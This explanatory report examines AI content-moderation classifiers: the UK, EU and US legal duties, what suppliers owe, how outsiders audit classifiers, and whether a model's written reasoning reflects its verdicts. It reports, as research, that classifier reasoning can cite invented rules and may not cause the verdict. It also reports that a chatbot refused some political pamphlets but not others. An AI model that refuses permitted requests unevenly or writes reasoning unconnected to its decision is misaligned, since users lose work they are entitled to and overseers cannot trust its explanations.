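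### The UK's duty to look for illegal content

Article 8 of the DSA rules out any general obligation to monitor what users post, but the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to look for some kinds of illegal content. Under section 10, services must use proportionate systems to prevent people from encountering "priority" illegal content, which includes terrorism, threats to kill and child abuse images. They must also take down any illegal content swiftly once they know about it. The Act has no exemption for small firms, though what counts as proportionate depends partly on a service's size.

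The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of practice, and a service that follows them counts as complying. The first codes, in force since March 2025, recommend that certain services use hash matching to detect known child abuse images. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed that some services should also have to check whether sufficiently accurate technology exists to detect content such as fraud or encouragement of suicide, and use it if it does. That technology would often be a classifier. Separate rules apply to private messages.

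A service must treat a post as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that somebody committed an offence with the necessary intent, and no such grounds to infer a defence (section 192). The drama club's notice shouldn't meet this test, since the words "Julius Caesar" suggest that nobody intends a murder. But the standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's, so services will sometimes have to remove posts that a court would find lawful. A classifier that sees only the text has little evidence of intent.

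The penalties encourage services to remove content. A service that fails in its safety duties risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Section 22 also requires it to "have particular regard" to freedom of expression, but that duty is much harder to enforce in a single case. Users can complain about a removal, including when automated detection did not work as the terms describe, but the Act creates no equivalent of the EU's settlement bodies. A service can also avoid difficult legal judgements by banning more content in its own terms. A ban on all talk of killing is easier for a classifier to apply than the law on threats, but it would also cover the play.

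Supporters of the duty reply that waiting for reports leaves the first victims unprotected, especially from fraud and grooming, which people often don't recognise until it is too late. This is a strong argument for detection, but detection doesn't require automatic removal, because a service can send uncertain flags to a moderator.

### The United States

US federal law gives the drama club no general right to an explanation or an appeal. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects a platform from most claims over what its users post. It also protects good-faith removal of material the platform considers objectionable, even if the First Amendment protects that material from the government. The platform therefore faces about the same legal risk whether it deletes the notice or leaves it up, so Section 230 gives it little reason to prefer either.

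Texas and Florida passed laws to limit which posts platforms could remove and to make platforms explain individual decisions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court returned both cases to lower courts without a final ruling on whether the laws were valid. The majority told those courts to consider whether the explanation rules unduly burden platforms' expression, which includes their selection of posts. A US version of Article 17 might therefore not survive a challenge.

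In her separate opinion in that case, Justice Barrett asked whether a person with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell a language model to remove "hateful" content and the model determines what is hateful. The Court has not settled this question, and the answer could depend on how the platform uses the classifier. A platform that writes a detailed policy and checks that the model follows it can plausibly describe the removals as its own editorial decisions, and has a stronger case than one that applies a supplier's default categories without examining them.

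The main change in 2026 comes from the Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, if that person didn't consent to its publication. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The law covers AI-generated fakes as well as real photographs, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it.

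The Act protects platforms that remove an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and doesn't require them to let the person who posted it object. A platform can be penalized for refusing a valid request but usually not for granting a false one. A platform short of staff therefore has reason to delete everything people report, and somebody could abuse the process to take down a news photograph. Supporters reply that such images spread within hours and that victims shouldn't have to win a dispute before an image is removed. Letting posters object after removal would reduce the risk to lawful images without slowing the removal.

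| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a platform look for illegal posts? | No general duty | Yes, for priority offences | No general duty, but it must look for known copies of reported intimate images |
| Must it explain a removal? | Yes, individually | Mainly through its terms and answers to complaints | No federal duty |
| Must it offer an appeal? | Yes, except small firms | Yes | No federal duty |
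| Main pressure to over-remove | Liability after a clear report | Large fines for weak detection | A 48-hour deadline with protection for mistaken removals |

### What suppliers owe

The DSA places its duties on whoever provides the service to users. A company that only supplies a classifier doesn't host users' posts, so it needn't explain removals or hear complaints. Some suppliers are also operators. In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox very large platforms (*Gesetz über digitale Dienste*, 2026). OpenAI therefore has DSA duties for ChatGPT, but these don't extend to a forum that runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard on its own computers.

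The EU AI Act regulates suppliers directly, but its strictest duties apply to uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring and border control, and not to ordinary platform moderation. The Act's right to an explanation (Article 86) depends on the same list, so it doesn't help the club. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) describes a package of amendments to the Act as final. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the package delays some requirements, eases obligations for smaller organisations and extends restrictions on uses such as intimate deepfakes. None of these changes would give the club a claim.

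Article 53 of the Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. But a model that only sorts posts into categories may not count as general-purpose, and free open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose systemic risk. A forum that downloads an open classifier may therefore get no legally required documentation. Even where the duty applies, the information goes to the company building on the model, not to people whose posts the model misclassifies.

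Data-protection law comes closer to covering the supplier. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a contract or consent justifies such a decision, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Removing one notice probably isn't significant enough, but suspending a trader's account could be.

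In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice applied this article to a company that only supplied a score. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay debts, and a bank had refused someone a loan based on its score. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the person might be unable to get an explanation, because the bank can't explain the score and SCHUFA, which can, would not have made a decision.

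A forum that bans people whenever a hosted classifier's score passes 0.9 is in a similar position to the bank. But SCHUFA scored people, whereas a moderation service usually scores a post and often processes it only on the operator's instructions. The supplier of an open-weight model never receives the post, so the GDPR doesn't make it responsible for that decision. The *SCHUFA* argument therefore applies most strongly to a hosted service that assigns risk scores to accounts, and least to a downloaded model that judges one post.

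EU lawmakers may also loosen Article 22. The Commission's proposal would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. *Digitaler Omnibus*, from the German news site netzpolitik, reports that national governments agreed their position on the data package on 21 October 2026, so the proposal was not yet law at that point. The UK has already relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept a right to human intervention.

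Contract law mainly helps users against the operator. In 2024, an Amsterdam court found that X had broken both the DSA and its contract with Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher. X had made his account harder to find after he posted about the EU's plans to combat child abuse material. In a parallel case, the court applied the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Mekić could bring the contract claim because he had an agreement with X, whereas the drama club has no agreement with the company that built the network's classifier.

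The operator's agreement with the supplier rarely fills the gap. The Apache 2.0 licence of gpt-oss-safeguard provides the model "as is", without a warranty. A large network might negotiate for tested error rates, advance notice of retraining and help with appeals, but a town forum has to accept standard terms. New EU product liability rules, which apply to software sold after 9 December 2026, cover injury, damaged property and destroyed private data, but not an author's loss of audience.

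### Should suppliers have duties?

The best argument for placing duties on suppliers is that they have information operators lack. If a fixed-category classifier flags a notice containing the word "murder" because annotators labelled every use of the word as violent, only the supplier can check the training data and find the cause. The operator has to explain a decision whose reasons it doesn't know. A supplier can also correct a mistake for all its customers at once.

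Duties on suppliers would also help users of small platforms, who have the fewest rights under the DSA. The law doesn't require a firm with two employees to offer an appeal. Such a firm also can't test a classifier in several languages, but its supplier may be one of the largest companies in the world.

However, a supplier doesn't know how an operator will use the score. A score of 0.83 could lead one forum to send the post to a moderator and another to close the author's account. With a policy-reading classifier, the operator may also have written the rule that caused the removal. Making the supplier answer to users would let operators blame somebody else for their own choices. The supplier would also need to see the posts to judge complaints, which would send more private information to AI companies.

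Liability could make the classifiers worse. If suppliers had to pay for missed threats but not for wrongly flagged plays, they would train their models to flag more. If they had to pay for both, some might stop releasing open models, since they can't correct or withdraw downloaded copies. Small forums would then depend more on hosted services. It is also unclear who the supplier would be when one company trains a base model, another turns it into a classifier and a third hosts it.

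These objections are convincing against making suppliers generally liable to users, but much weaker against requiring them to inform operators. A supplier could provide its labelling instructions and its error rates by language and type of content, and warn customers before an update changes what scores mean. None of this requires access to anyone's posts, and the supplier of an open model could publish the instructions and error rates with the model. Article 25(4) of the AI Act already requires something similar for high-risk systems. Companies that supply components must agree in writing to give the system's maker the information it needs, though most free open-source components are exempt.

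An information duty also has drawbacks. Detailed labelling instructions could help spammers avoid detection, and a small supplier might struggle to test its classifier in 24 languages. A regulator could let suppliers withhold the most easily exploited details and state which languages they haven't tested. The operator would still have to test the classifier on its own posts, but it would know what to test first and could give the drama club a better explanation than "violence, 0.83".

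A hosted supplier that sets the threshold or recommends account bans has more control over the result, so there is a stronger case for giving it duties to users as well. For example, the law could require it to keep the score and the model version until the appeal period ends. Otherwise, the supplier might replace the model, leaving an operator who investigates a complaint five months later unable to reproduce the verdict.

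## What users and outside auditors can find out

Suppose the network tells the drama club only that "Come and watch us murder Julius Caesar on Friday" broke its rule on threats. The rule may be badly written, the model may have received a different version of it, the threshold may be too low, or the model may have failed to recognise the play. The club would need a different argument in each case, but it can't tell from the network's notice which one applies.

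### What someone needs to contest a decision

| Information | What the drama club could check |
|---|---|
| The policy text given to the model | Whether it left out the published exception for fiction |
| The content given to the model | Whether it included the poster attached to the notice |
| The model, its version and its settings | Whether other people have found that it misreads such posts |
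| The score and the threshold | Whether the notice was a close case |
| The reason for the verdict | Whether the model took the notice for a real threat |
| A way to rerun the case | Whether the model gives the same verdict again |

After war broke out between Israel and Hamas in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove posts from the region under its rules on violence, hate speech and harassment. The Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Meta set up to review its moderation, describes one result in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). Meta removed a video of a strike in Gaza and then rejected the user's appeal. Both decisions were automatic and based on a classifier's score. A user who knew only the written rule couldn't have argued that the threshold was the problem.

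A rerun tests the original decision only if it uses the same model, policy, content and settings. Even then, a model that writes out its reasoning may word it differently each time and occasionally reach a different verdict. If a model flags the content in 60% of runs, a single rerun has a 40% chance of clearing it. Ten reruns would probably show that the case is close.

The network should also keep the model's original output. In *MARS* (2026), a system for analysing malicious software, a language model makes claims about a program and a fixed formula turns those claims into a score. Anyone with the stored claims can repeat the calculation exactly, but running the model again may produce different claims.

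### What hosted, open and private systems reveal

The table shows what an outsider can usually learn about a classifier if the platform using it discloses nothing extra.

| | Hosted service | Open-weight model | Platform's private system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The supplier's category definitions | Only sample policies, if the operator writes its own | The published rules, which may differ from the model's instructions |
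| Model and version | Often only the service's name and interface version | The exact model, if the operator has named it | Whatever the company chooses to announce |
| Score | Available for any text the outsider submits | Available if the model produces scores | Unavailable |
| Threshold used | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Rerun | Possible until the supplier changes the model | Possible indefinitely, but only with the operator's policy and settings | Possible only for the company and people it admits |

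All five commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues audited in 2024 gave a version number for their interface. Only two gave a date for the model behind it, and only one named the model's version. A supplier can replace the model without changing the interface, so the interface's version number doesn't identify which model classified a post.

An open-weight model solves that problem, because an outsider can keep a copy of the exact version. But the copy doesn't include the network's policy or threshold. If the network used gpt-oss-safeguard, the club would also need to know whether the network had set the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

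Users and outside auditors can find out the least about private systems. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) assures users that people still write the company's policies and design, train and evaluate its AI systems. That describes who is responsible, but nobody could use it to check a verdict. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that the Board has had early access to Meta's new system based on language models, but the access is confidential.

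### Does written reasoning explain the verdict?

OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss-safeguard presents the model's written reasoning as a way to understand and audit its decisions. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy supplied. For example, the model might cite a ban on "depicting assassinations" that isn't in the platform's policy. OpenAI doesn't give a figure for how often this happens.

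OpenAI avoided training the model's reasoning directly. If a company rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write better-looking reasoning without changing how it decides. Reasoning that hasn't been trained this way is more useful for studying the model, but less suitable for showing to users unedited.

Software can catch invented rules by checking each rule a classifier cites against the policy. It is harder to tell whether a real rule led to the verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. It reports that some models recognised a harm and then answered "safe", while others argued for allowing a text and then flagged it.

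Passing both tests wouldn't show that the reasoning caused the verdict. Wang and colleagues trained their model on reasons from another model, which was given the correct verdict and asked to write a reason to match.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested whether reasoning improves verdicts by training two versions of a small Llama model on the same examples. One wrote its reasoning before the verdict, and the other gave only the verdict. Their F1 scores were 81.35% and 81.42%. When Na had a reasoning model write new reasoning for the same inputs, the verdict changed on only 5% of them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 2.5% of verdicts on text changed in a similar test.

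Na also used a simple statistical test, called a probe, to look for the verdict in the model's internal state. The probe's confidence that a text was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the end. Na concludes that the verdict was fixed before the model wrote its reasoning.

The stable verdicts are fairly weak evidence for this, because a model could reach the same verdict through different reasoning and still need that reasoning to get there. The probe is better evidence, but it shows only that information about the verdict was present early on. A more direct test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. According to the summary in *MARS*, Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that models' reliance on their reasoning varied between tasks and models.

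Na's tests mostly involve familiar harms, and Na expects reasoning to matter more for policies with several steps. This fits the earlier test in which researchers deleted the rule a text had broken and found that Qwen3-4B was more likely to change its verdict to "safe" when it reasoned in writing. Written reasoning may therefore have little effect on a verdict about an open threat but matter when the model has to apply an exception.

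A coherent reason is also poor evidence that a verdict is correct. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes a test in which a classifier guessed a model's verdicts from its written reasons, with the words that named the verdict hidden. It guessed correctly about 97% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It was guessing the model's own verdicts, whether they were correct or not, so mistaken verdicts probably come with fitting reasons too. A moderator who checks only whether a reason makes sense could approve many mistakes.

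Estimates of how often a model's reasoning includes what influenced its answer depend on the method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares three methods on the same 10,276 cases from general language models and reports estimates of 70%, 74% and 83%. For one model, two of the methods differed by 31 percentage points. A supplier that advertises "faithful" reasoning should therefore say how it measured faithfulness.

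### Reasons for users and traces for engineers

gpt-oss-safeguard writes its trace, the full text of its reasoning, in a channel that users don't normally see. The short reason that an operator can request is part of the answer itself. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the reason is that a post "compares a protected class to animals". The same answer includes the entry "confidence: high", but this is a word the model wrote, so an operator can't treat it as a tested probability.

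A user mainly needs a short reason that they can check against the post and the rule. If the network wrote "This post threatens to kill a named person on Friday", the club could reply that the person is Julius Caesar, who died in 44 BC. This would rebut the stated reason even if the model reached its decision some other way, just as an appeal court can reject a judge's reasons without knowing what the judge was thinking.

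Users can also use rule numbers to decide what to argue in an appeal. In Majumdar and colleagues' Bluesky test, when Gemma 4 labeled a post rude and Qwen3.5 allowed it, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions. A user appealing a verdict like Gemma's would do well to argue first that an exception applies.

An engineer needs the longer trace to look for the cause of repeated mistakes, such as a model that overlooks the exception for fiction. But the trace shows only a possible cause, which the engineer still has to test, for example by deleting the rule the model cited and running the post again. If the model still flags the post, that rule probably wasn't decisive, unless another rule also covers the post.

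Na suggests using a fast classifier without reasoning and generating an explanation only when somebody requests an audit. This would save a lot of computing power, but the explanation would be a justification written after the decision, and the network should tell users that. The explanation could also hide bias. If a classifier flags a post because it contains the word "gay", a model asked later to explain the verdict might mention only an insult in the post.

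### How outsiders can test a classifier

Anyone with access to a hosted service can send it texts and record the scores without the supplier's help. This is called black-box testing because the tester sees only what goes in and what comes out. It can show error rates on chosen texts, as Hartmann and colleagues' audit did, but not how often such texts appear on a platform or what the platform does with the scores.

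The results also depend on the auditors' choices. The services divide hate speech into different categories, so Hartmann and colleagues had to decide which categories matched each dataset, and then used the highest score among them. They ran their main tests in spring 2024 and again that summer, with consistent results, but a supplier could change its model at any time after an audit.

Auditors can also estimate how much each word affects a score. They hide words in different combinations, send each version to the service and calculate each word's average effect, called its Shapley value. Suppose a service scores the drama club's notice as follows:

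| Words the service can see | Score |
|---|---:|
| Neither "murder" nor "Caesar" | 0.10 |
| "murder" only | 0.70 |
| "Caesar" only | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.50 |

Adding "murder" to the notice raises the service's threat score by 0.60 without "Caesar" and by 0.45 with it, an average of 0.525. Adding "Caesar" lowers the score by 0.05 without "murder" and by 0.20 with it, an average of 0.125, which is not enough to offset "murder".

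Testing every combination of the notice's nine words would take 512 queries. A comment of 48 words has about 280 trillion combinations, so auditors have to use a sample. Even with sampling, this part of the audit took two weeks of continuous requests to Perspective and Microsoft's service. The method identifies which words influenced the score, but people still have to judge whether they should have.

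Auditors can test for unequal treatment more directly with matched sentences that differ only in the group they name. This test doesn't depend on anyone's labels, and it avoids the problem that posts about one group may be harder to judge than posts about another. But the two sentences must otherwise mean the same thing. "Jews control the banks" repeats an old antisemitic lie, while "Christians control the banks" doesn't, so a higher score for the first isn't evidence of bias. Hartmann and colleagues therefore used mostly short, explicit statements. Their artificial sentences didn't mention disabled people, and they found too few real examples to draw a firm conclusion about that group.

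The Oversight Board also tested chatbots for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), Claude agreed to write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles but declined to write one about Thailand's king or China's leader. This is good evidence of unequal treatment, but it doesn't show its cause. Because the test used requests to a chatbot, it also can't show whether a moderation system would remove such a pamphlet.

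With an open-weight model, auditors can run as many tests as they can afford, rewrite one clause of a policy while keeping everything else the same, and examine the model's internal state. Na's probe, for instance, would have been impossible on a service that returns only scores. But the auditors' results apply to a platform only if it uses the same version of the model with a similar policy and settings.

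Platform data shows what happened to real posts. Bluesky's posts and labels are public, so Majumdar and colleagues could compare its decisions with those of other models. But they couldn't see the human moderators' rules, and could give the models detailed rules only for the labels Hive applies.

Violations are so rare in ordinary traffic that researchers need large samples to measure recall. Bluesky's system found 3 of the 24 violations in a random sample of posts, but its true recall could plausibly be from 3% to 32%. To find ten times as many violations, researchers would have to label about 10,000 posts. They also need access to removed posts to identify the ones a platform removed by mistake.

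### The case for model cards

A model card gives outsiders some results from a supplier's own tests. Margaret Mitchell, who led the 2019 paper that introduced model cards, co-wrote Rodriguez and colleagues' November 2026 article on OpenAI's classifier for images of child abuse. They argue that operators need performance figures to choose thresholds and decide when to involve human reviewers. Researchers can also use published figures to see which weaknesses to work on, and publication could lead to standard measures for comparing tools.

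OpenAI's card describes the model's design, intended use and categories, gives basic details of its training and test data, and breaks down performance by age, race and sex. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that companies fear criticism or even legal liability if they publish such figures, but reply that hiding a weakness doesn't remove it. OpenAI's card did expose the company to criticism over a racial gap in detection, while suppliers that published nothing avoided similar scrutiny. Voluntary disclosure therefore puts the most open company at a disadvantage, which is a good reason to expect cards from every supplier.

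A model card is useful only if its tests match the task the model will be used for. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard gives results in 14 languages, but the test consists of general knowledge questions in a chat. At its highest reasoning effort, the larger model answered 84% correctly in German and 60% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that the test doesn't directly measure how well the model classifies posts. The results give a forum in Nigeria reason to worry about the model's performance in Yoruba, but they don't show how many harmless posts it would flag.

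For a policy-reading classifier, the card should also include the policies used in its tests, because results under one policy may not hold under another. Even a good card can't explain a particular removal. The drama club might learn from it that the model often misclassifies fiction as threats, but would still need to know the instructions the network gave the model.

### The Oversight Board's recommendations

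The Oversight Board makes binding decisions on individual posts, but its policy recommendations to Meta are not binding. The Board accepts that large platforms need automation to find violations, but objects to automated enforcement that doesn't take context into account. In one of its early cases, a classifier removed an Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the picture. After the Board's decision, Meta improved its handling of text in images. During 30 days in 2023, the change helped send 2,500 posts to human review that Meta would previously have removed.

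In its 2024 paper, the Oversight Board recommends that platforms tell users why their post was removed and whether a person or a machine made the decision. It also recommends letting users add context when they appeal. Meta has introduced this option. In February 2024, it received more than seven million appeals over hate speech removals, and eight in ten users who appealed added context. Of those, a third chose "it was a joke" and a fifth said they were raising awareness. These answers give reviewers information that a classifier can't get from the post alone, though some may be untrue.

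The Board also wants platforms to learn from successful appeals. A reviewer at Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images, and Meta's systems then removed copies of it automatically. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case. A platform could avoid this by automatically reviewing any rule or model whose decisions it often reverses.

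In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI models for moderation. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations. They also called for independent oversight, regular audits based on actual performance, and publication of Meta's test results. The EFF, a US digital rights group, also recommends regular audits for bias and says automation should help human moderators without replacing them.

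Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by December 2025, according to the company's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). A response isn't always a promise to act. The Board is still working out what to recommend about language models. In October 2026, it asked the public how companies should test these systems and what they should tell users about them.

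### Does disclosure help people evade the rules?

Platforms have a reasonable objection to publishing all this information. If scammers know which wording a model flags and what score leads to removal, they can adjust their posts until the posts stay up.

Secrecy hasn't prevented evasion so far. The Oversight Board gives examples of terms people use to get past automated systems, such as "unalive" for death and "dinner parties" for anti-vaccine groups. Disclosure could still make evasion easier.

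Being able to test different wordings probably helps an evader more than reading the policy does. If each new wording has a 10% chance of getting past a classifier, independently of the others, an evader has a 90% chance of succeeding within 22 attempts. Evaders can already run such tests on free hosted services and open-weight models if the platform uses the same model in a similar way.

Meta also warns some users before they post something its systems flag as a possible violation, so that they can edit it. Over 12 weeks in 2023, more than 100 million pieces of content triggered these warnings. The warnings could help someone find wording that the classifier doesn't flag, but Meta evidently thinks helping users avoid mistakes is worth that risk.

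Contesting a decision requires much less testing. A network could rerun the classifier on only the original post and let a human reviewer try variations. It could tell the drama club which clause it applied and that the case was close, and give the exact threshold only to an auditor. This would help the club appeal, but a scammer would learn little from it about which new wording would work.

The objection that publishing details helps people evade a classifier is strongest for spam and fraud, where people have a financial reason to keep looking for gaps. It is much weaker for rules on insults or threats, because ordinary users need to know these rules to follow them. If only auditors can see some details, users have to trust the auditors' conclusions. Auditors can reduce this reliance on trust by publishing their methods and error rates, even if they keep the threshold and the test posts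 private.
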